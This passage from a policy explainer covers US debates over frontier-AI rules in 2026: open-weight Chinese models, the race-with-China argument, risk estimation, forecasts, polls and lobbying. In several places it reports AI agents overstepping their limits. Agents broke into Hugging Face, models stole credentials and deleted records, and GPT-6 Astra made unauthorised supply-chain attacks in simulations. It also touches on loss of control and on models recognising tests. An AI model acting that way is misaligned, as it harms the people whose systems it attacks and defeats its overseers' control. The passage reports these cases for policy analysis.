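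The last two rows concern open-weight models, and most of the best ones are Chinese. Mozilla produced the 4.4-month estimate, and Tom's Hardware notes that Epoch AI's is about the same. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* explains that the engineer Sebastian Raschka got the 64-day figure by looking up when a closed model had first matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. Other major open-weight models trailed closed ones by two to six months at release. The gap may be wider in the abilities that worry governments most, since a joint US-British assessment found Kimi K3 well below the newest American models in cyber capability.

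### Why access rules do not reach open weights

American developers can vet and monitor users only while a model stays on servers that they or their partners run. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can use it without an account, and an order from Washington cannot delete the file from a disk in another country.

A developer can still change what a model learns before release. To make Kimi K3.1 Pro safer, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent, doubling its failure rate. The model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33 per cent.

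The small effect fits Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits came from general improvements in programming and reasoning. A developer could not remove much more of the ability without making the model worse at the work customers want it for. Anyone with enough computing power can also retrain the downloaded model on the missing material. Mozilla's set-up for running Kimi K3 calls for 64 or more AI chips, so most people who can download the model cannot afford to run it themselves. But they can rent it from a hosting company, which may or may not check what they do.

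In late July, days after Kimi K3 came out, the White House hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models by the end of that week, including Nvidia, Microsoft and eventually OpenAI and Google. A ban would mainly bind law-abiding users, who may need Chinese models to defend themselves. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, safeguards on closed American models blocked the company's requests for help, so it defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

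In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the next Congress to scrutinize American companies that host Chinese open-weight models. US law at least reaches these companies, and they could screen customers much as closed developers do.

### Would rules lose the race?

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, argued against a moratorium on AI development in September, saying "we will lose our edge to China". He said that AI had to be safe but that developers could choose to slow down themselves, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. The White House uses the same reasoning against regulation more broadly. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* (2026) reports that when Trump signed a law on 3 December to speed up permits for energy projects and data centres, he contrasted American "red tape" with China's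 record of building nuclear plants. That law concerns construction, but the administration has made staying ahead of China the aim of its overall AI policy.

The argument holds only if rules slow American developers enough to matter relative to their lead, China does not slow down as well, and the lead is worth more than whatever the rules would prevent. It is strongest against a halt, which is what Johnson was talking about. Even Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants to pace frontier development, accepts that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead without letting Chinese projects pull ahead.

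Rivalry with China is a much weaker argument against a short delay before release than against a rule that slows development. Suppose the US lead is 6.5 months and a rule holds every finished model for 30 days of testing while its developer works on the next one. The public then gets each model a month late, and the lead in public models falls to 5.5 months. It stays there even after ten models, because the delays do not accumulate. If a rule instead halved the speed of American development and China kept its pace, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and be gone in 13 months. Disclosure duties would be less of a burden than either rule, at least for companies that already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. They would mainly take up the time of a small number of skilled staff, and would take up more if each state required something different.

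Some rules would protect the US lead. If the Institute for Progress is right, distillation shortens that lead by about six months, far more than a month of testing would. Requiring developers to verify customers or secure model weights to a fixed standard would make copying harder. Developers have their own reasons to do both, but strict checks reduce sales, and when a company skips them, part of the harm falls on the rest of the country. This argument supports security rules but not much else. For example, it doesn't support requiring developers to publish more about how a model works, which could even make copying easier.

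The same reasoning applies to chips. America's advantage in computing power is many times larger than its advantage in models, and the government can shrink it by allowing exports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would provide more computing power than China could produce at home before 2028 or 2029. The administration warned that regulation would lose the race, yet it approved 879,000 chips for Chinese buyers, which probably put the lead at greater risk than light reporting duties would. The Commerce Department answered that its conditions would keep China from overtaking the United States.

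Critics of the race argument also say that a country gains nothing from an unsafe lead. The country with the most capable models is the first to suffer if they escape control, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face, an American company, were American models. A rival can also erase the lead in an afternoon by stealing poorly guarded weights. But this argument depends on how likely serious harm is. Someone who thinks current models pose little danger can reasonably prefer to stay ahead, and Americans would be no safer if a reckless Chinese developer took the lead.

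Supporters of the race argument rarely say how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at GovAI, reports asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer. Qian argues that measured gaps hardly affect the debate, because people point to some other Chinese advantage whenever China's models look comfortably behind. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but cannot use it for AI without more chips. Its supposed advantage in talent also looks doubtful, because 87 of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.

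Qian may be too relaxed about the models themselves, given that an open-weight model recently came within 64 days of a public American one. But the question about the size of the lead is fair. If no lead is ever large enough, "get ahead first" rules out regulation permanently, no matter what the models can do.

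## How severe are the risks, and why do assessors differ?

Whether a safety rule is worth losing some of America's lead over China depends on how much harm the rule would prevent. Assessors broadly agree on what could go wrong, but their estimates of how likely it is differ enormously. Some of the gap reflects real disagreement about AI, but much of it arises because assessors estimate the likelihood of different events, such as one that kills a million people in one study and one that kills 50 in another.

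### Building an estimate

A developer's test shows what a model can do, but the risk also depends on who would misuse that ability, how often they would try and how much damage they would cause. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for capability but not for risk. American aviation rules, by contrast, require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

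One method of estimating the risk multiplies four quantities: the number of people or groups able to attempt an attack, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm if it does. The difference between the results with and without AI is AI's contribution to the risk.

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Suppose 20 groups could attempt a biological attack, each has a 1 per cent chance of trying in a given year, and a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. A model raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points:

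20 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 100,000 = 400 added deaths a year

If the model raises the chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points, it would add 20 deaths a year. This figure and the earlier estimate are both long-run averages. The earlier estimate equals one extra successful attack every 250 years, and this one equals one every 5,000 years, so in almost any given year there would be no added deaths.

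Suppose 5 per cent of people succeed at a task without a model. If one assessor thinks a model raises this to 7 per cent and another thinks it raises it to 5.1 per cent, their estimates of the added risk differ twentyfold, even if they agree on everything else. No affordable trial could show which is right. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 7 per cent, and about 750,000 in each group for a rise to 5.1 per cent. The largest laboratory trial so far had 153 people in total.

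### Two real attempts

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. The estimate assumes that there are no new safeguards and that a future AI lets an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and helps people produce attack plans that experts judge satisfactory.

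With such an AI, the number of people able to carry out the whole project rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The chance of an epidemic grows by a smaller factor than the number of capable people because most of the people added belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try than trained biologists. Even among biologists with doctorates, Righetti expects only about three in ten million to try in a given year. The result depends directly on this rate, which is too small for anyone to measure.

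Righetti estimates the yearly chance with AI at between 0.15 and about 13 per cent, so the low end equals the central estimate without AI. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower figures of 0.1 per cent without AI and 0.6 per cent with it. Their agreement is only modest support, since they had all read the same analysis. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no effect as large as the one Righetti assumes for a future AI.

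Cyberattacks are easier to model because so many happen. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack and found that the AI of 2025 raised expected losses in seven. But most of those figures came from language models playing the part of experts. Human specialists estimated AI's effect on only one kind, ransomware against smaller companies, and their figures for the added risk were sometimes more than ten times higher than the simulated experts'. The specialists disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that an attack succeeds. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

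### Official assessments

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues rate each main risk separately, in words. They find good evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks, mostly to carry out familiar kinds of attack faster or on a larger scale. They think other causes have probably contributed more than AI to the growth of data theft, and they do not know whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. On biological weapons, they accept that models match experts on many tests of knowledge, but are uncertain how much this matters while materials and equipment remain hard to get.

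They describe loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood that could be extremely severe. Some experts they cite find it implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. They define it more strictly than usual, counting only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face break-in would not qualify, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it noticed them.

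US intelligence agencies are more concerned with what rival states do with AI. The Defense Post's *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report* reports that the agencies call AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" in their annual threat assessment and warn that adversaries use it to strengthen their armed forces, cyber operations and global influence. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as a major subtheme of the assessment, which covers its use in combat and its economic importance but not disinformation. This ranking is hard to compare with an estimate of how likely a disaster is, because a technology can be important to national power without making any particular disaster likely.

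Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) mainly contributes measurements. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compiles two years of its tests in areas critical to national security and public safety. Such results help to estimate an attacker's chance of success, but they cannot show how many people would attack or how much damage they would do. AISI also studies what models do without being asked. In September 2026, it found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people then install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The finding is a warning about the model's behaviour, though nobody outside the simulations was harmed.

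### What experts forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over several rounds, in which they could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters about human-caused epidemics. The table gives median estimates, except for Saeri and colleagues' figure, which is an average.

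| Forecast | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | To the end of 2050 | 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow AI progress | An AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2030 | 0.08% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid AI progress | The same | By 2030 | 1% |
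| Saeri and colleagues | AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks kill over a million people, cost over $100 billion or do comparable harm | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 21% |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | A human-caused epidemic kills 100,000 people, if AI has several specified abilities | Each year | 1.5% |

The 21 per cent figure looks too high compared with the other estimates. The institute's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance by 2031 to an event that needs only 50 deaths to qualify. Saeri's panel gave nearly the same chance to a seemingly far worse outcome from a single category of risk. One likely reason is that the institute asked about one event, while some of Saeri's panel may have added up several years of losses. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so losses from AI-assisted fraud could eventually total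 more than $100 billion without any single disaster. The panel could also count intangible harms, such as the collapse of democratic institutions. Saeri and colleagues call their figures a summary of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. They note that forecasting tournaments with a much higher threshold, 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

The study is more useful for comparing the risk with and without mitigation. The panel's estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21 to 12 per cent when it assumed that governments and companies would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The panel evidently expected moderate measures to help a great deal, although each expert may have imagined different ones.

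In the epidemic study, the specialists estimated the risk at 0.3 per cent a year without the specified AI abilities and five times that with them. One of those abilities was matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Newer models can probably do this, judging by their virology scores, but the higher estimate also assumed other abilities.

The institute's forecasters thought a deadly or very costly AI event was most likely to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They ranked the deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower. Many discussions of severity still focus mainly on biological attacks because a single successful one could kill so many people. A failure at a power company is more likely, but its worst case is smaller.

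Assessors often disagree about the danger because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. In the institute's slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The experts put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. The models that weakened HAWK and broke into Hugging Face already fit the slow scenario poorly, though they had nothing like the physical skills described in the rapid one.

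The institute's cybercrime forecast will be the easiest to check. Its experts expect losses reported to the FBI to more than double to $46 billion in 2031 even if AI progress is slow, and to reach $70 billion if it is rapid.

### The sceptics

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that it may transform society, but expect this to take decades because people and organisations are slow to adopt a technology and change how they work. They also expect people to stay in control of it. They distrust estimates of extinction risk as a basis for policy, and would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can have powerful models. For example, an email filter can stop a deceptive message whether a person or a model wrote it.

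Kapoor and Narayanan do not regard AI as harmless. Kapoor was in the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers. Their argument fits the cyberattacks of autumn 2026 well, since organisations could have fixed most of the weaknesses involved without changing any AI model.

Slow adoption of AI is less reassuring when only defenders are slow to adopt it. Bengio and colleagues point out that hospitals and power companies hesitate to use AI security tools that lack standard quality checks, while attackers have no such constraint. The Hugging Face break-in also didn't depend on wider adoption, because the company that made the agents was still testing them.

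David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, rejects the industry's gravest warnings. At a conference on 16 September, after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower frontier development, Sacks said, "The hoax is promoting this idea that humanity is going to be extinct." White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that Sacks was objecting to claims that AI would end civilisation very soon. Sacks added that existing regulations hold companies responsible for harmful tools.

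Forecasters partly agree with Sacks about the next few years. The institute's experts put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1 per cent, even assuming rapid progress. But an earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3 per cent, which is too high to dismiss as a hoax if it is roughly right. Sacks's objection also doesn't apply to smaller disasters, so someone who thinks extinction is impossible could still accept every number in the illustrative calculation above.

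### Why the evidence does not settle it

Tests can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is because they differ from real operations. A model may do well because its training data included the answers, or because nobody was defending the network. It may do badly because the testers gave it poor tools, because it recognised the test, or because it failed at one step that a human partner could easily have handled. In biology, a realistic trial could also break the law or a weapons treaty. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) added that variable biological data and the role of hands-on skill make it hard even to establish what people can do without AI.

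Developers hold much of the best evidence, and outsiders cannot easily reproduce it because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies may exaggerate danger to advertise their products, as critics often assume, but they also have reason to play it down because an alarming result can delay a release or invite regulation. Readers therefore cannot correct for this bias by adjusting every figure in the same direction. Letting outsiders see the internal evidence, as Anthropic did for METR's review, works better.

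There is little history from which to estimate the risk of the worst events. Suppose 30 years pass without an epidemic started by a lone attacker. The chance of this would be 74 per cent if the true yearly risk were 1 per cent, and 96 per cent if it were 0.15 per cent. Those 30 years would therefore be only slight evidence for the lower figure, even though the difference between the two yearly risks is about as large as the whole effect Righetti attributes to AI. Specialists must rely on judgement instead, and Righetti notes that experts on nuclear terrorism reached vastly different conclusions with similar models.

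AI also changes faster than institutions can assess it. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents reliably failed at longer tasks. By July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were working together on an attack that lasted days. The US threat assessment came out in March, three weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. An estimate of severity that was reasonable at the time may be a poor guide now.

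### Observed harm and extrapolation

| Risk | Harm so far | What assessors extrapolate |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Breaches and lost services, with AI's share often unclear | Widespread attacks through unknown flaws, including on infrastructure |
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | None that these assessments attribute to AI | The whole path from a model's advice to mass deaths |
| Models acting outside instructions | Stolen credentials and deleted records | Sabotage, or a model that nobody can stop |
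| Over-reliance in war | Possibly the deaths in Minab | How often faster targeting will lead to wrong targets |
| Gains by rival states | Large-scale copying of American models' answers | The effect of a smaller US lead on military power |

Some of these risks require much more extrapolation from current evidence than others. Predicting a serious AI-driven attack on infrastructure requires few new assumptions, because models have already completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment and criminals use AI agents against real networks. The main unknown is how well models cope with active defenders. An engineered epidemic involves several steps that no trial has covered. A lasting loss of control is the most speculative risk, because experts do not agree on which abilities a model would need to cause one.

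Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt ineffective or harmful rules if they act early, but they may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Waiting does the least harm where early failures are small and people can learn from them, as with most cyberattacks. It could do far more harm with an engineered epidemic, because the epidemic itself might be the first clear evidence of the danger.

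## How wide is the agreement that the risks exist, and why does it not settle the rules?

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans accepted that AI carries risks, as did the leaders of both parties in Congress and, with some reversals, President Trump. Congress had still not agreed on rules for frontier models. These facts are compatible because "agreement about AI risk" can refer to four different claims: that the risks exist, that they are severe, that government should act, and that a given rule would help.

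A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the next. A bank's head of security may know that models help hackers and still expect the losses to stay manageable. An investor may fear a catastrophe but trust developers more than Congress to prevent it. A senator who wants a law may vote against a particular bill because it would delay useful models without catching dangerous ones.

### What the public believes

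In late September, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent held this view, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Only 8 per cent thought development was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

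Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center called the relative lack of party division striking, given how divided Americans are on almost everything else. Public concern also predates the year's incidents. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 52 per cent again in June 2026, just before the break-in at Hugging Face.

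People agree much less on how severe the danger is, and poll results depend heavily on the question. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A Politico poll from the same month, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), found that 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found that only 33 per cent rated the risk of extinction as high. Many people evidently worry about extinction without expecting it. Far more respondents in the October poll, 73 per cent, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems.

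Large majorities want the government to act. Two-thirds of the October respondents, including 54 per cent of Republicans, thought it was doing too little to regulate AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91 per cent considered guardrails important, and 86 per cent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The 86 per cent figure is more informative because the question included a drawback, though not its size. A "guardrail" can mean anything from a published document to a ban, so the 91 per cent figure is weak evidence of which law people would accept.

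Support falls when pollsters name a drastic measure. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 30 per cent of respondents wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 per cent preferred to slow down. Politico's poll offered only pausing or continuing, and 48 per cent chose a pause while 31 per cent opposed one. Some people who only wanted development to slow down probably chose the pause because there was no middle option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

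These polls show that a politician who backs some form of regulation runs little risk with voters, though they are not evidence about what the models can do. Quinnipiac's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71 per cent preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails.

### What party leaders accept

When Congress returned from recess on 14 September, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on frontier testing, China's access to chips and AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure. "If Trump does not act, Congress must," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Hakeem Jeffries, his House counterpart, wanted immediate action to slow development.

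The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, also accepted that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures", as WSVN's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reports. But he thought the industry's warnings about the end of humanity were overstated. He opposed an emergency session of Congress and wanted the companies to police themselves. Neither he nor Jeffries set out concrete steps.

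Other Republicans went further than Johnson. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", though he thought regulation should start with the industry. Senator Josh Hawley wanted to give the government's informal testing a firm legal basis. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but his deputy, John Barrasso, saw no proposal close to a vote.

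The House Republican Policy Committee accepts in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that frontier models can find unknown flaws, write working exploits and run complex operations with little human input. So the Republicans are reluctant to regulate despite knowing the cyber evidence.

Democrats disagree with one another too. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them, wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. Others favor safety reviews or mandatory reports on catastrophic risks. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. In early December, CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. The ideas included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation,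 mandatory incident reports and a requirement to keep a working "kill switch".

### From "hoax" to "I don't mind guardrails"

In June, Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which acknowledges that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations" that require coordinated action. The preceding paragraph of the order credits America's lead to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The order therefore accepts that the risk exists and that government has a role, but rejects one type of rule, compulsory licensing.

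Trump's remarks in September were harsher. On the 13th he told reporters that "we can put guardrails", but said unnamed "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). In a phone call to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, Trump said that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

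In early November, days after the midterm elections, President Donald Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the risks were manageable. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that he was also open to working with Democrats on safeguards.

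On 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. In Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*, he opposed any form of "globalist regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, which relied on White House pool reports, gives the phrase as "robust regulation". The difference matters because someone can oppose international rules and still sign a strong American law. "Globalist" fits his long-standing objection to international governance of AI. In both versions, however, he then opposed anything that would "control" and "stifle" the technology.

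The main changes between September and November were therefore his tone and his new willingness to negotiate. He had mentioned guardrails even before the "hoax" remarks, and his condition about China stayed the same throughout. He had not named a rule he would accept.

| | Risks exist | They are severe | Government should act | Rule they favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, November | Yes | No, manageable | Perhaps, if China gains nothing | None named |
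| Mike Johnson | Yes | Less than the industry warns | By bringing companies together | Self-regulation |
| Josh Hawley | Yes | Enough to need federal testing | Yes | A testing programme in the Energy Department |
| Hakeem Jeffries | Yes | Yes | Yes, at once | Slower development, without details |
| Bernie Sanders | Yes | Yes | Yes | A ban on superintelligence |
| The public | Large majority | Divided | About two-thirds want more regulation | Independent standards; divided on a pause |

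### Different fears and different regulators

People who agree that AI is dangerous often have different dangers in mind. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about autonomous agents. A rule that satisfies the first group, such as strict checks on customers, may do nothing about the danger that worries the second.

For many voters, the main fear is job loss rather than a security risk. In the October poll, 65 per cent saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that his greatest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Testing models for hacking skill would not address that worry, and a bill that offered only such tests might not win his support. The parties also differ, with Republicans giving more weight to competition with China and Democrats to environmental harm.

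People are also divided over whom to trust with AI. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is a poor basis for self-regulation. But AP-NORC found that 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, and only 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of it. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 per cent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

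In Fox News' December 2025 poll, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach over racing ahead of countries such as China. They were split on who should oversee AI, with 28 per cent choosing the industry, 26 per cent the states, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president.

Politicians disagree about this too. Under the June order, the NSA decides which models are dangerous enough to count as covered frontier models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would rather put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it". Her objection would stand even if she agreed with the NSA about every model, because voters still could not judge whether the agency was doing its job.

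### When is a test worth the delay?

Two people can agree on the facts about a model and still reach opposite conclusions about a rule. The figures here are purely illustrative. A model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a test before release would prevent half of that harm:

0.01 × $100 billion × 0.5 = $0.5 billion

The test is worth $0.5 billion on average, so it is justified if delaying the release costs society $0.2 billion but not if the delay costs $2 billion. Delay can be costly because it postpones useful work, including work that reduces risk, such as repairing software flaws. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the result.

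| Assumption | Value of the test | Net result if delay costs $0.2 billion | Net result if delay costs $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $0.5 billion | +$0.3 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| 5% chance of harm | $2.5 billion | +$2.3 billion | +$0.5 billion |
| Test prevents only a tenth of the harm | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion | −$1.9 billion |
| Developer counts only the $10 billion of harm that it would pay for | $0.05 billion | −$0.15 billion | −$1.95 billion |

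Experts' actual estimates of catastrophic risk differ by much more than the factor of five between the first two rows, so a disagreement about probability alone can reverse the conclusion. But a poor test is not worth requiring even when the danger is real, so a person can accept the first three claims and still reject a particular rule.

The calculation also treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. Many people would disagree, because society can absorb a predictable cost more easily than a disaster. Someone who weights catastrophic losses at five times their dollar value would set the threshold at $2.5 billion and accept even the expensive delay. Someone who doubts that officials would end a delay on time might instead assign the delay a higher cost.

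Experience will not easily correct either of them. At a 1 per cent chance of harm, 99 models in 100 would have been harmless without the test. The test prevents only half the harm, so if it either stops a disaster completely or misses it, it might avert one disaster in 200 releases. People would see the delay at every release but would not see the disaster that the test prevented.

The last row of the table shows why a sincere developer may still oppose a worthwhile rule. If the company bears the cost of the delay but would pay for only a tenth of the damage, it loses money on the test at either price.

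### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies whose profits depend on AI rules have spent heavily to influence those rules. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other AI billionaires put tens of millions of dollars into the midterms to elect friendly candidates and lobby for light regulation.

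Advocates of stricter rules spend money too. Irreplaceable, a group that wants to halt all frontier development, launched a campaign in early December with a budget of at least $1 million. It modeled the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute pushes for mandatory audits of frontier developers. The industry's known spending is much larger, but the figures for the two sides cover different activities, and neither is a total.

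Direct access to the president may have mattered more than campaign money. In November 2025, Huang told Trump in the Oval Office that a patchwork of state laws could cause the United States to lose the AI race, and White House advisers with ties to Silicon Valley made the same case. Trump told the group that he should address the issue by executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Silicon Valley Campaign to Win Trump Over on AI Regulation*. Both sides then lobbied over the plan, and some drafts were more favorable to the states.

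Something similar happened before the June order. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after prominent technology executives objected, and later signed a narrower text. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the two versions. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, and the signed order gives it up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted a limit of 14 days.

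These episodes don't prove that money or access decided the outcome. Trump already opposed heavy regulation, and Huang may simply have told him what he wanted to hear.

### Do the leading companies want to shut out rivals?

Vice President JD Vance found it suspicious that so many frontier companies were "begging the government to regulate them" and compared their pleas to a Trojan horse. In regulatory capture, companies bend regulation to their own benefit, for example by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. Asking for regulation is only weak evidence of regulatory capture, because even a well-meaning developer has reason to want a rule that binds everyone. A company that takes an expensive precaution alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

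The charge of self-interest is older than the current dispute. In 2023 Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, noticed that OpenAI asked for regulation only of models above a certain threshold, which left out everything it was already selling. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that OpenAI was meanwhile lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI law. West complained that the companies wanted rules too weak to affect them. That is also self-serving, but it is nearly the opposite of seeking rules that keep out competitors.

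Most of the evidence from 2026 fits West's version better than Vance's. Companies that wanted to burden their rivals should have welcomed a long government review, but some in the industry tried to cut it from 90 days to 14. OpenAI and Google eventually signed the July letter against restrictions on open-weight models, even though free models compete with their paid ones. The letter is weaker evidence than it looks, because both companies have released open-weight models and a public letter may not match what their lobbyists ask for in private.

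The leading companies also disagree about the rules. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that those talks would let the industry regulate itself. Both companies have supported some outside assessment of how they develop models, so their dispute is over how strict the rules should be.

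Whether a rule shuts out rivals depends mainly on whom it covers and what it costs. California's SB 53 applies only above a compute threshold, so it does not burden a small start-up. A competitor that grows past the threshold takes on the law's duties, but if they cost $10 million, they would add only 5 per cent to the cost of a $200 million training run. If a law had no threshold, the same $10 million would ruin a company with ten employees.

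A compulsory licence would be more open to abuse, because an established company could lobby the licensing office to delay a competitor's model without harming its own business. A ban on open-weight releases would also directly protect sellers of closed models, whether or not it improved safety.

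## Should government testing before release be voluntary or compulsory?

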